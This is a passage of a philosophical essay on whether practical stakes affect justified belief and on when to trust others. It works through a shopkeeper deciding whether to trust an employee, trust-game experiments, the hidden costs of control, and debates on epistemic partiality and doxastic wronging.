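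The experiments may miss an effect that stakes have in real situations. Jackson, in *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, suggests that readers are too detached from a fictional character for his stakes to affect them, and that stakes could still influence judgments about a task people face themselves. Bob's story is also about opening hours, and people may require more evidence about a babysitter's intentions.

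Even if ordinary judgments ignored stakes, that would not refute the argument from action, because the argument does not rely on how people talk. Rose and colleagues accept that their results bear only on theories meant to explain everyday claims to know. But the argument from action has other critics. In *The Pragmatic Encroachment Debate*, Roeber (2016) finds insurmountable problems both in arguments from cases and in arguments from principles about knowledge and action.

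### Whether the cost of refusing can lower the standard

If the danger of a mistake raises the standard for belief, the harm of refusing to trust might lower it. Fantl and McGrath quote with approval the philosopher Christopher Hookway's remark that the greater the risks of inaction, the readier people are to act on limited evidence. According to Gao, in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, time pressure also tends to lower the standard, and Mark Schroeder counts the harm of missing out on a true belief as well as the harm of having a false one.

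Gao describes a woman whose husband the army has reported missing in a war. If he came home and found her remarried, he would probably kill himself. In one version, she and her children cannot survive unless she remarries soon. In the other, she can support herself and wait. Gao finds it intuitive that in the first version, but not the second, she may be in a position to know that he is dead. Her poverty more plausibly justifies her remarrying than helps her know what happened to him.

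The baker and the hardware seller raise the same problem. If the standard for belief followed the trust threshold, a credence of 0.7 would justify the baker, but not the hardware seller, in believing that the man was honest. Worse, the threshold falls to zero when closing would cost as much as a theft. The baker could then be justified in believing that a man was honest even though she thought he was probably a thief. If the cost of refusing can lower the standard at all, the standard must have a minimum.

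Fantl and McGrath avoid this result because they give only a necessary condition for justified belief. Their condition also applies to all the baker's choices, not only to whether she hands over the keys. With a credence of 0.7 that the man is honest, she should count the takings when she gets back, which she would not bother to do if she were certain. So she is not choosing as if he were honest, however much bread she has to sell.

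### Bribes and Ferris wheels

Anyone who thinks practical stakes affect justification has to say which stakes count. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, repeat an objection that Worsnip first made in 2021. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment usually want the danger to the child to count, but not bribes, threats or the hope of heaven. Worsnip examined the most promising principles for separating them and argued that none excludes every kind of bribe and threat. Not everyone objects to counting religious stakes. Salari and Azadegan (2026) describe a revival of Pascal's wager on which knowing that God exists takes less evidence than knowing that he does not, because a person who wrongly rejects God could lose eternal life.

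Sarzano's *In Defence of Moderate Pragmatism* answers Worsnip with the philosopher Sarah Moss's distinction between the risks and the costs of believing. Roughly, a risk arises only if the belief is false, as with the danger to the child, whereas an ordinary bribe pays out either way. But a bribe or threat can also be made to depend on whether the belief is true. Suppose the shopkeeper's rich uncle will fine her £1,000 if she believes that her employee is honest and turns out to be wrong. The fine is a risk in the same sense, and it also seems to count on Fantl and McGrath's condition. Believing would cost her nothing if the employee is honest, but at a credence of 0.7 it would cost her £300 on average, so she is better off not believing. It is odd to think that her uncle could take away her justification when he has told her nothing about the employee.

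Stakes also change faster than evidence does. Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, imagines Sam riding a Ferris wheel with a steady credence of 0.98 that her seat belt would hold if she leaned out. At the bottom she could fall only four feet, but at the top she could fall to her death. If stakes set the standard for belief, then each time she reaches the bottom she should believe that the belt would hold, and each time she reaches the top she should stop believing it. She could lose money this way. At the top, she might pay 2 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the belt would not hold. At the bottom, believing that the belt would hold, she might pay 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it would. She would then have spent $1.01 on two tickets that together pay $1.

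Sam avoids the loss if she bets according to her credence and ignores her belief, but then it is unclear what her belief is for. Schroeder still defends pragmatic encroachment, and argues that the best cases for it are those where the belief would be stable. The babysitter example is not obviously one of them. If the couple believed in the babysitter's good intentions whenever they thought about the tomatoes and stopped whenever they thought about the child, they would be changing their minds about her character without learning anything about her.

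### When the evidence permits two attitudes

Stakes may affect what a person should believe without changing what her evidence justifies. Leary, in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, suggests that the stakes in the standard examples provide only practical reasons about what to believe. Quanbeck and Worsnip develop a version of this idea that depends on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can permit more than one attitude.

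They illustrate it with two Manchester City fans, Liam and Noel, who have built a statistical model of football results. Manchester City are top of the league and about to play Norwich City, who are bottom. The model gives Manchester City a 0.9 probability of winning, and both men adopt that as their credence. Liam goes on to believe that Manchester City will win, while Noel, who is more cautious, suspends judgment. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither has made a mistake about the evidence.

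The two fans differ in how they balance William James's two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true belief is worth 1, a false belief costs w, and suspending judgment is worth nothing. Believing is then better than suspending when

p > w/(1 + w).

This is the trust threshold with the value of being right in place of the gain from an honest partner. If Liam sets w at 4 and Noel sets it at 19, Liam will believe anything with a probability above 0.8, while Noel will require a probability above 0.95. Quanbeck and Worsnip see no uniquely correct way to weigh the two aims, though some weightings may be unreasonable. They add that Liam could as reasonably have been as cautious as Noel, so Liam himself could reasonably either believe or suspend judgment on the same evidence.

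Practical considerations can then determine which of the permitted attitudes you ought to take. In the first train case, you may believe that the train stops at Foxboro or suspend judgment, and little depends on which you do. In the second, your evidence still permits both, but believing would be imprudent, so overall you ought to suspend judgment. Fantl and McGrath would say that you have too little evidence to be justified in believing, while Quanbeck and Worsnip would say that your evidence is good enough to permit belief but that you have a practical reason to demand more of it.

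Permissivism also allows for situations in which evidence permits belief without compelling it, which Rinard's proposal about believing for practical reasons lacked. Quanbeck and Worsnip agree that nobody could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 for a million dollars. But they think that when someone has settled on a credence of 0.9, practical reasons can move her either to make up her mind or to keep the question open. Hieronymi could object that deciding to stop asking a question the evidence has not settled is not the same as believing an answer. The objection has some force, because Liam believes and Noel does not, even though both have credences above 0.85 and would accept the same bets. Liam's belief must therefore consist in something other than his confidence.

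Bribes are less of a problem for this view, because a bribe could affect what a person ought to believe overall only if the evidence already permits the belief, and it could never make an unjustified belief justified. The view also partly answers Berker's objection that evidence and usefulness cannot combine into a single verdict. The evidence determines which attitudes are permissible, and practical reasons determine which of those a person ought to hold, so nobody has to weigh the two against each other. Quanbeck and Worsnip leave open what a person should do when morality demands a belief that the evidence forbids.

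### Trust at 0.9 and at 0.5

Suppose that after several months the shopkeeper's credence in her employee's honesty has risen to 0.9. On Quanbeck and Worsnip's view, her evidence probably permits her either to believe that he is honest or to suspend judgment. If she would work better with him once she stopped wondering, that is a good reason to believe it. If she is about to let him carry the month's takings to the bank, she may have a good reason to suspend judgment.

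The strength of that second reason depends on what believing would lead her to do. If believing he is honest would make her stop counting the money, the possible loss counts against the belief. If she can believe he is honest and still count the money, the possible loss counts only against not counting it. Quanbeck and Worsnip's view is compatible with either account of belief, whereas the usual case for pragmatic encroachment requires believing and relying to be closely tied. Whichever attitude she takes, her credence is still 0.9, so if the trust threshold for the month's takings is 0.98, she should not send him to the bank alone.

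If her credence is 0.5, she has no such choice. Quanbeck and Worsnip are inclined to think that nobody may believe a claim in which their credence is 0.5 or lower, and the formula may explain why. Believing at even odds is worthwhile only if w is less than 1, which means that being right matters more than not being wrong. But someone with those priorities would have an equally good case for believing that the employee is a thief. The shopkeeper should therefore suspend judgment even if she would like to think well of him, but she may still have good reason to give him the keys.

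It is harder to tell whether her original credence of 0.7 is high enough to permit belief, because Quanbeck and Worsnip do not say exactly where the threshold is. In one of their examples, a friend is starting a doctorate and is in every respect a typical student in a field where about one student in four fails to finish. Quanbeck and Worsnip think you may believe that your friend will succeed, and that you might even wrong your friend by suspending judgment. If a probability of about 0.75 is enough there, 0.7 may be enough for the shopkeeper.

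This also applies to the friend who asks you to believe that she did not make the mistake at work. If you are 90 per cent sure she is telling the truth, you may be able to believe her for the sake of the friendship without misjudging the evidence. If you think she is as likely to be lying as telling the truth, you can still stand by her, but you should not believe her yet.

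## Trust that helps to make itself true

Someone who finds that others trust him may behave better as a result, whereas passengers' beliefs don't affect whether the train from Boston stops at Foxboro. Trust can therefore help to bring about the conduct that the truster expects, and a person might have good reason to trust even if the evidence beforehand was too weak to justify trust on its own.

William James's best case for believing ahead of the evidence was that some beliefs help to make themselves true. He pointed out that whether somebody likes you often depends on whether you meet him halfway and assume that he does. If you stay aloof until he proves it, he will probably never come to like you. James also thought that a few bandits can rob a whole train because they count on each other, while each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone helps him. If each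 passenger believed that the others would resist, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

Each passenger only needs to expect the others to act, because that makes it safer for him to act too. He need not care what anyone thinks of him. The new friend, however, acts well because you have trusted him, a tendency called trust-responsiveness.

### Why people live up to trust

Philip Pettit builds this response into the definition of trust. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), he says that to trust someone in the full sense is to rely on him openly, expecting that this will give him more reason to do what you are relying on him to do. You might expect this because you think he is trustworthy, and a trustworthy person takes it seriously when someone depends on him. Or you might expect it because you think he wants to be well thought of. Trusting him shows that you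 have a good opinion of him, which he will lose if he abuses your trust.

A vain employee might therefore not steal from the till when a modest one would. Handing him the keys also conveys a good opinion more convincingly than praise would, since the shopkeeper stands to lose money if she is wrong. Pettit doubts that people can build this kind of trust through the internet alone, because someone who can change usernames has little reputation to protect.

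Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, distinguish two kinds of disappointment that a trusted person may want to prevent. The truster may be disappointed by what happens to her, which matters to the trusted person if he sympathises with her. She may also be disappointed in him, which matters to him if he respects her. They borrow an example of the second kind from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In *Oliver Twist*, Mr Brownlow trusts Oliver with some books, and Oliver is distressed to think that people will tell Mr Brownlow he has stolen them.

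Oliver wants to keep a good opinion that he already deserves, whereas McGeer (2008), in *Trust, hope and empowerment*, considers people who do not yet deserve one. On this account, hopeful trust shows someone what he could become. For example, a man convicted of theft may think of himself as a thief, but an employer who leaves him in charge of her shop gives him a different picture of himself to live up to.

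She can hope for this without believing it will happen. Carter describes optimism as a pattern of attention. A parent who lends a teenager the car can dwell on the teenager's good traits and the times he has exceeded expectations, and still not believe he will bring it back.

### When being trusted tips the balance

Suppose the shopkeeper gains £10 by leaving her employee in charge if he is honest, and loses £30 if he is not. Her trust threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. Suppose also he will be honest with probability 0.6 if she shows that she distrusts him, and 0.8 if she trusts him.

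| | Probability that he is honest | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | | £0 |
| Leave him in charge but show distrust | 0.6 | −£6 |
| Trust him | 0.8 | £2 |

Trusting him is her best option only because it changes what he does. If she put 0.6 into the formula because that is how often such men are honest with employers who suspect them, she would turn him away. She should instead use the probability that he will be honest if she trusts him.

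Suppose that of ten men like him, six would be honest and two would steal however she treated them. The other two would steal if she distrusted them but not if she trusted them. These two have no settled intention for her to discover, because what they intend depends partly on whether she trusts them.

A suspicious shopkeeper would have trouble finding this out. If she employed many such men and showed them all that she distrusted them, four in ten would steal, and she would conclude that they are honest 60 per cent of the time. She would be right about how they behave towards her. Participants in the experiment with 56 videos became less cynical when they learned what everyone had done, but complete records of her staff would not help the shopkeeper unless she treated some of them differently.

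### An experiment on perceived confidence

Bacharach and colleagues looked for trust-responsiveness in an experiment at Oxford in 2001. Eighty people, mostly students, took part in sessions of eight, with four trusters and four trustees in each. If a truster trusted her trustee and he honoured the trust, they each gained £3. If he abused it, he gained £4.50 and she lost £3. The game had three versions, which differed only in what happened if she refused to trust him.

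In the "gratuitous" version, the trustee got £3 anyway, so trusting him was no favour to him. The experimenters compare this to a neighbour who goes away for the weekend on an impulse and leaves a note asking you to feed the cat. In the "kind" version, the trustee got nothing unless the truster trusted him. The "needy" version was the same, except that the truster lost £1.50 if she refused. An escaped prisoner of war who asks a cottager for shelter is needy in this sense, although he does the cottager no kindness by asking.

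Before each choice, the truster stated how likely she thought her partner, the trustee, was to honour trust. The trustee saw the average figure from the three other trusters in the session rather than his own partner's, because a truster who expected her partner to see her figure would have had reason to exaggerate. He used the average to guess what his partner had said, then decided whether to honour trust without knowing whether she had trusted him.

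| | Gratuitous | Kind | Needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusters who trusted | 33% | 52% | 61% |
| Average stated confidence | 28% | 38% | 32% |
| Trustees who honoured trust | 27% | 40% | 52% |
| Estimated rate if trustees perceived no confidence | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Estimated rate if trustees perceived complete confidence | 21% | 70% | 92% |

In the kind and needy games, trustees were much more likely to honour trust if they thought their partners expected it. In the gratuitous game, this belief made no detectable difference. When trustees perceived no confidence, the estimates for all three games were the same, so kindness and need had no effect by themselves.

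The link between confidence and honesty might instead arise because people who mean to be honest assume that others expect honesty of them. Bacharach and colleagues reply that this would have produced the same pattern in all three games, whereas the pattern differed between games. Their reply has some force, but honest people might also form different beliefs about what their partners expect in different games. The evidence would be better if the experimenters had assigned levels of confidence at random. The experiment also had only 40 trustees, each of whom played four times, and the difference between the kind and needy games was only just statistically significant.

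Trust-responsiveness did not always make trust profitable. In the kind game, a truster needed a 50 per cent chance of success to break even, but only 40 per cent of trustees honoured trust. In the needy game, she needed only a 25 per cent chance because refusing to trust was expensive, and 52 per cent of trustees honoured trust.

### Whether to believe it in advance

Suppose a truster in the kind game had convinced her partner that she was 90 per cent sure of him. By the experimenters' estimates, he would then have honoured her trust about 65 per cent of the time, which is more than the 50 per cent she needed for trusting him to be worthwhile. But if she really had been 90 per cent sure, her belief would have been much stronger than the evidence supported, even though it helped to make itself true.

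Some levels of confidence would have been accurate if trustees had perceived them correctly. In the kind game, if trustees had seen that their partners were a little under 40 per cent confident, the same percentage of trustees would have honoured trust. In the needy game, the corresponding figure is about 85 per cent. Trusters in that game were only 32 per cent confident on average, so on these estimates they could have been far more confident and been right, if they had shown it.

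The shopkeeper can work out what to believe in a similar way. On the night before she hands over the keys, her evidence does not settle how likely her employee is to be honest, because that depends on whether she trusts him. Once she has decided to trust him and expects to follow through, her credence that he will be honest should be 0.8. Hieronymi could accept this, because the effect of the shopkeeper's trust on his honesty counts as evidence.

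It is harder to say what she should do if he responds only to sincere confidence. Suppose he can always tell what she really thinks, and will be honest with probability 0.6 if she doubts him and 0.95 if she believes in him. Whether she doubts him or believes in him, her evidence will support her attitude. She would prefer to believe in him, but while she doubts him she has no evidence that he will be honest, and knows only that she would have it if she believed in him.

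James would tell her to believe that her employee is likely to be honest. Clifford's complaint against the shipowner does not obviously apply to her, because the shipowner's belief did not make the ship any safer, whereas her belief would be correct once she held it. She would still have difficulty starting to believe it, because seeing that a belief would be useful is not enough to produce it, just as the rich uncle's £1,000 was not.

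In practice she can usually start by acting, for example by leaving him in charge for an afternoon and seeing how he takes it. If he seems pleased and the till balances, she has a little more reason to believe in him, and he has a little more of her confidence to respond to. James's new friends probably get to know each other in much this way. Few people judge sincerity so well that only full belief will move them, and the trustees at Oxford could respond only to what they thought their partners believed.

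### If the employee learns the motive

The shopkeeper might trust her employee mainly because she has read that trust makes people more honest. If he discovers this, he may feel no obligation, like Montaigne's servant. Pettit's account helps to explain why. If the employee honours her trust to keep her good opinion, he has less to lose once he learns that she never had a good opinion of him. Suppose the discovery would return the probability that he honours her trust to 0.6. Leaving him in charge would then make the shopkeeper £6 worse off on average, so she should not do so if the chance that he will find out beforehand is more than one in four.

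She can tell him some of this. If she has worked out that her credence should be 0.8, she can truthfully say that she expects him to be honest. Part of her reason is that he cares what she thinks of him, and he may not mind her knowing that, since most people would rather work for someone who assumes they have some pride. He would have more cause to object if she thought pride was his only reason to be honest.

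Hopeful trust is easier to admit to. She could say that she isn't sure he will manage it but thinks he can, and that she would like him to have the chance. She would not be pretending to be more confident than she is, so he would have nothing to find out. But if he responds mainly to how confident people are in him, as the trustees at Oxford seemed to, telling him her doubts could weaken the effect she hopes for.

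### Trusting someone in order to change him

Philosophers use the term therapeutic trust for trust given in order to make the other party more trustworthy. Carter divides it into two kinds. One is default therapeutic trust, Carter's term for the way ordinary trust tends to strengthen relationships even when nobody is trying to strengthen them. Suppose you ask a reliable colleague to deliver a sealed envelope to your boss. Your trust succeeds if she delivers it unread, whether or not the two of you are closer afterwards.

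In overriding therapeutic trust, the wish to build trust is what decides the matter. If you only wanted someone to look after your house for the weekend, you would ask a dependable friend. You ask your 16-year-old nephew because you want something more than a safe house. Carter holds that this kind of trust aims to build trust through successful trust, so it can fail in three ways:

- The nephew looks after the house, but the relationship is no stronger.
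- He throws a party and some of your things disappear.
- He looks after the house and comes to trust you more, but only because he spent the weekend reading false stories about sacrifices you had made for him.

Whether this kind of trust can succeed depends partly on the person trusted. In one of Carter's examples, you ask a troubled teenager called Diane to babysit, hoping to win her trust. You do not know that a recent trauma has led her to shut everyone out. She looks after the children well, but at the moment nothing you entrust to her could make her trust you. In another version, she is willing to trust people in general but has a deep grudge against you, and babysits because she needs the money. Carter calls the missing condition openness in the first case and reciprocity in the second.

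The person who trusts also needs to choose a suitable task. Carter describes a chief executive who gives a junior employee an enormous responsibility in the hope of starting a romance. The motive is bad, and the task is also so hard that the employee will probably fail. Asking a teenager to look after a small cactus for the weekend is too easy a task. The cactus will almost certainly survive, but the teenager will hardly feel trusted. Someone who is good at this kind of trust can judge which tasks are neither too hard nor too easy, which is a different skill from picking reliable people.

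Carter's standard for success is arguably too narrow. In the version with the grudge, Carter supposes that babysitting makes Diane more trustworthy in general, yet counts your trust as a failure because she trusts you no more than before. That is right if you wanted a closer relationship, but a shopkeeper who wanted to help a former thief become honest might be satisfied if he became honest, even if he still disliked her.

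Her wish to reform him affects her decision separately from any effect her trust has on his honesty. Suppose he would be honest with probability 0.7 if she trusted him. With £10 to gain and £30 to lose, trusting him is worth −£2, and a shopkeeper who cared only about the money should refuse. If she would also give £10 to see him succeed, her gain from his honesty is £20, the threshold for trusting him falls to 0.6, and trusting him is worth £5. She can reasonably trust him, although he is as likely to steal from her as from the shopkeeper who should refuse.

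### What control can cost

If people respond well to trust, they may respond badly to precautions. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game between a principal, who acted as an employer, and an agent. The agent had 120 points and could give up any number of them, and the principal received two points for each point given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice open or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions.

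Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Purely selfish agents would have given nothing without one, so imposing it could only have helped the principal. When Kosfeld and Falk asked agents how they felt about the minimum, most of those who had reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. The overall effect on the principal's earnings did not consistently rise or fall as the minimum increased.

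A weak precaution can do more harm than good if it offends the person being trusted. Suppose a camera over the shopkeeper's drawer offends her employee and reduces his probability of honesty from 0.8 to 0.6, but lets her recover some of what he takes. If she recovers half of each theft, her loss falls to £15, and leaving him in charge is worth 0.6 × £10 − 0.4 × £15 = £0. Trusting him without the camera is worth £2, so she would do better not to install it. If she would recover more than two thirds of each theft, the camera is the better choice.

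Several researchers have since found that control can reduce what agents give, but one set of replications largely conflicted with the original experiment and found mostly small hidden costs. Much like the original participants, the people in these replications still said that control would reduce their motivation in imaginary workplaces. In a further version that paid 228 people a flat fee whatever they chose, the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control. People may therefore object to control more readily when doing so doesn't reduce their pay.

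How the employer introduces a precaution also seems to matter. In another experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. If a shopkeeper counts the takings after her own shifts as well as her employee's, he may be less offended, because he can see the count as a rule of the shop rather than an opinion about him.

### People whom trust does not improve

An employee cannot respond to trust he does not notice. If the shopkeeper leaves everyone alone with the till because she is too busy to do otherwise, her new employee may learn nothing about what she thinks of him. Words alone may not help either. Bacharach and colleagues mention a census appeal that told householders "We're counting on you", which requires no sacrifice and is addressed to everyone. The shopkeeper would signal her trust more clearly by choosing not to install a camera she could easily afford.

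The trusted person also has to care about being trusted. The gratuitous game suggests that people may not care when the trust neither benefits them nor meets a need of the truster's. Bacharach and colleagues add that a person who feels no sympathy or respect may take great confidence in him as a sign that he is being taken for granted. For example, an employee may be annoyed when a shopkeeper cheerfully trusts him to close up every Saturday while she goes out with friends. Whether an AI system can respond to trust at all is a further question.

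Trust is most dangerous with someone who intends to exploit it, because he can use the access it gives him. Two of the ten men in the earlier example would steal however the shopkeeper treated them. She gains £2 by trusting such men only if these two take no more than they would from an employer who watched them. If they take more than £40 each because she has stopped watching, she loses money on average, even though her trust has made two other men honest. A thief who knows about trust-responsiveness also has a reason to seem touched by her confidence, so his gratitude on the first Saturday is weak evidence that her trust has changed him.

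## Whether trust can be owed to the other person

So far, the case for trusting the employee has rested on what he or the shopkeeper would gain by it. He might instead tell her that he has done nothing wrong in her shop and that she has no right to think of him as a thief. If he is right, she owes him her trust whether or not either of them benefits. People usually defend such duties by appealing to friendship, respect or fairness.

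### What friends owe each other

Suppose someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with someone and then ignored that person's calls, knowing this would break their heart. Sarah Stroud, the philosopher who devised this case, thinks a good friend would question the story harder than a stranger would, look for a kinder explanation, and believe it. Mason (2023), in *Epistemic Partialism*, quotes her remark that as a good friend "you actually believe your own spin". Stroud and the philosopher Simon Keller independently concluded that good friends sometimes believe better of each other than the evidence warrants. Both accept that this is poor reasoning by ordinary standards, so on their view a person cannot always be both a good friend and a good judge of evidence.

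Stroud argues that friendship rests partly on esteem for the friend's character, so anyone committed to a friendship has reason to protect that esteem. She adds that someone who defended Sam in public while privately thinking the worst of him would be a poor friend. Keller (2018) puts more weight on what friends do for each other. In *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, he argues that people need friends partly because they are not fully virtuous, and that a friend may therefore shape his beliefs to help the other person even when this takes him further from the evidence.

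Some of this apparent bias may be good reasoning, because you know more about a friend than a stranger does. Suppose a rumour like the one about Sam is four times as likely to spread if it is true as if it is false. A stranger who starts with even odds that Sam would behave so badly should raise his credence to 0.8. You start at 0.1 because you have known Sam for years, so you should raise yours only to about 0.31.

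Kawall (2013), in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, makes a similar point about one of Keller's cases. Eric goes to hear his friend Rebecca read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually bad. Keller thinks Eric should listen for strengths he would not look for in a stranger's work. Kawall replies that if Eric notices a clever running metaphor he would otherwise have missed, he has learned something true about the poem. He would misjudge it only if he ignored its faults, and neither Keller nor Stroud thinks friendship requires that.

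Stroud also cites psychological studies in which couples with flattering views of each other were happier together. Kawall points out that the researchers had no independent measure of what the partners were like, so they counted a view as flattering if it was more favorable than the partner's view of themselves. By that standard, anyone who saw the talents of a woman whose abusive husband had destroyed her confidence would be under an illusion.

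Katherine Hawley took a more moderate position in *Partiality and prejudice in trusting* (2014). She held that people should trust their friends, though not every friend in everything, and that friendship may supply reasons for trust that go beyond the evidence. The idea that friendship supplies such reasons is easier to accept about trust than about belief. Mason lists Hawley among the philosophers who explain loyalty to friends through attitudes such as trust and hope, which do not require outright belief.

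A general habit of thinking well of a friend can also harm him. If Sam has started gambling, he needs someone to notice. He also may not want biased support. *Epistemic Partialism and Taking Our Friends Seriously*, also by Mason, takes up David Enoch's suggestion that a friend who wants you to think well of him on the evidence really wants the evidence to favour him. Mason concludes that you should take Sam's view seriously, by hearing his side and trying to see what he saw, but may still decide he behaved badly.

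Sometimes the case against a friend looks bad even after a fair hearing. In *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, Soter (2025) imagines that Mateo's best friend Shelby may have cheated in a statistics exam. A teaching assistant saw her staring at her arm, where there is now a smudge of ink. She has cheated before and lied about it, and her mark is much better than usual. Soter thinks Mateo may conclude that she probably cheated, but owes it to her to accept that nobody has shown her to be guilty. He would then defend her to others, give her an important part in the next group project and stop himself brooding on the last time she cheated. Soter compares this to controlling one's temper, where a person still feels angry but doesn't act on it.

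This partly answers the worry about someone who accepts a colleague's innocence at work and then voices doubts over lunch, because Mateo would have to keep his doubts in check at lunch too. But it doesn't help him if Shelby asks him directly whether he believes her, because he would then have to either lie or hurt her by admitting that he isn't sure. In studies that Soter cites, participants thought a close friend should believe more favourably than the evidence allows, so many people would feel let down in Shelby's place. But if Mateo has listened to her, checked what he could and stood by her, it is hard to name anything more he could honestly have done.

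### Whether a reasonable belief can wrong someone

The employee is not the shopkeeper's friend, so he would have to appeal to something people owe each other more generally. Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue in *Doxastic Wronging* that people can wrong each other simply by what they believe. In their main example, you have struggled with alcohol for years but have been sober for eight months. At a reception, a visiting speaker spills wine on your sleeve. You drink nothing and go home proud of yourself. Your spouse smells the wine, and you can see from her eyes that she thinks you have been drinking.

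You can see why she might think so, but it still hurts. Basu and Schroeder think she owes you an apology for the belief itself. If she apologised for not asking you first, or for letting her suspicion show, but still believed you had been drinking, you would not be satisfied. Similarly, they say that if someone crosses the street to avoid a black man and later apologises for crossing, but still thinks he is dangerous, the apology will seem insincere.

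Yet people do not normally owe apologies for things they had adequate reason to do. If Daniel misses lunch with you because his father is dying, he may say sorry, but he has not wronged you. Your spouse could likewise reply that she had good evidence that you were drinking. Basu and Schroeder answer with a moral version of pragmatic encroachment. Because it would be so hurtful for your spouse to believe that you were drinking, she needs more evidence for it than she would need to believe that you had eaten at the reception. Even on their account, a fully justified belief cannot wrong anyone.

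Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reply that your spouse's evidence might be strong enough to meet even the higher standard. They also change the example so that she never quite believes you have been drinking. When she smells the wine, her credence that you have been drinking rises from 0.1 to 0.8. You would be almost as hurt by this, and might want an apology too. But a higher standard for belief gives her no reason to ignore the smell when she estimates how likely it is that you drank.

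She might have estimated badly. To go from 0.1 to 0.8, she must think the smell is 36 times as likely if you drank as if you did not. If she had remembered how often people spill wine at parties, she might have thought it only nine times as likely and stopped at 0.5. You could then complain that she had jumped to a conclusion. If 0.8 was the right figure, it is less clear what you could complain about. Feeling wronged does not show that she wronged you, since people can feel wronged by a tornado that destroys only their house, as Basu and Schroeder acknowledge.

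Your spouse can ask you what happened. Enoch and Spectre allow that she may owe you a hearing before she makes up her mind, and they think duties of this kind could explain at least part of the feeling that she has wronged you. *How Can Beliefs Wrong* (2018) takes the idea further by treating beliefs as ways of relating to other people. It draws on what P. F. Strawson called the participant stance, roughly the attitude of dealing with someone as a fellow person instead of as a problem to manage. When you tell your spouse about the speaker and the wine, she can take your word as a reason to think it happened or treat the story as another symptom.

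Even if she takes your word seriously, she may still doubt you. Suppose a sober person with wine on his sleeve would always tell her about the spill, while someone who had been drinking would invent such a story half the time. Your explanation should then lower her credence that you drank from 0.8 to about 0.67. She has given your word the weight it deserves and still thinks you probably drank. This is sad for both of you, but it would be harsh to blame her.

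### Why people trust strangers they doubt

Many people behave as if they owed trust even to strangers. Dunning and colleagues collected the low estimates of strangers' honesty described earlier. They also asked participants in their trust game what chance of winning they would want before risking the same $5 on a lottery with the same prize.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that the stranger would return the money | 45% | 59% |
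| Average chance of winning wanted in a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Participants whose own answers supported trusting | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who trusted | 64% | 56% |

About twice as many people trusted the stranger as their own estimates and tolerance for risk justified. To test whether the extra people trusted to avoid insulting the stranger's character, Dunning and colleagues told some participants that the stranger would have to decide by flipping a coin. This slightly improved the odds of getting money back, but the proportion who handed over their $5 fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Participants also thought it less rude to keep the money when a coin would decide, and this difference statistically accounted for the fall.

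Other explanations have less support. People trusted just as often when their choice was completely private, so they do not seem to have been trying to impress anyone. They were no keener to bet on a coin flip when a win would also pay another person, so generosity does not explain their trust. The best predictor of trust was how tense or guilty people expected to feel if they withheld it, which explained 13 per cent of the variation in their choices, compared with 9 per cent for their estimate of being repaid. Of those who trusted, 41 per cent did not want to or had mixed feelings about it, but only 18 per cent had such doubts about whether they should.

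These results suggest that people feel a duty not to show distrust. They are not evidence that people feel a duty to believe strangers are trustworthy, because many of the participants who handed over their money still thought they would probably lose it. The fact that many people feel an obligation also doesn't prove that they have one. And even though it may be a little rude to refuse a stranger $5, politeness is a poor reason to risk much larger sums, such as one's savings.

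People can also exploit this reluctance. Dunning and colleagues mention research on financial advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure should make the advice easier to turn down, but it can make it harder, because a client who then says no seems to be calling the adviser dishonest. Similarly, a thief who wanted a shop's keys could act hurt when the shopkeeper asked for a reference.

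### Correcting for one's own prejudice

The employee would have a stronger complaint if the shopkeeper doubted him because of prejudice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects that Ripley is responsible for the disappearance of her boyfriend, Dickie, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition rather than fact. Fricker thinks that a hearer who notices such a prejudice in himself should give the speaker more credibility to make up for it. Frost-Arnold calls this corrective trust.

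Correcting for prejudice sometimes makes the hearer more accurate. Suppose Greenleaf gives Marge's story a credence of 0.4 and realises that he would have given 0.6 to a man with the same evidence. He should move to 0.6. But someone who is only beginning to notice his prejudice may not know how large it is. Frost-Arnold argues that Greenleaf would then lack good evidence for any particular new figure but would still have a moral reason to trust Marge, because dismissing her does her an injustice. For the purposes of his search, he could accept that she is right and work out what to ask Ripley and where to look next.

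Asking Ripley some questions would do little harm if Marge were wrong. But Frost-Arnold allows that a greater harm can outweigh the injustice of disbelieving someone. For instance, Greenleaf should not have Ripley locked up because of a premise he adopted to avoid wronging Marge.

In fairness, Marge can claim only the credibility she would have had without the prejudice, and for some speakers that may be low. The employee's conviction for theft is evidence, so the shopkeeper is not prejudiced merely for considering it. She would be if she also trusted him less because of his accent, or assumed that everyone with a conviction will steal again. If her best estimate is that bias has lowered her credence by 0.1, she should raise it from 0.7 to 0.8. Raising it to 0.95 to prove to herself that she is fair would make it inaccurate.

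### What a court presumes

The employee might also say that he is innocent until proven guilty. In a criminal trial, the court must acquit the defendant if the prosecution fails to prove its case. This presumption of innocence governs what the court does. A juror who thinks the defendant probably did it must still vote to acquit if she has a reasonable doubt, but she may keep her belief. Mateo can likewise accept that nobody has shown Shelby to be guilty while suspecting that she is.

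Courts require so much proof because a wrongful conviction is so bad. If it is k times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting has the better expected outcome only when the probability of guilt is above

k/(k + 1).

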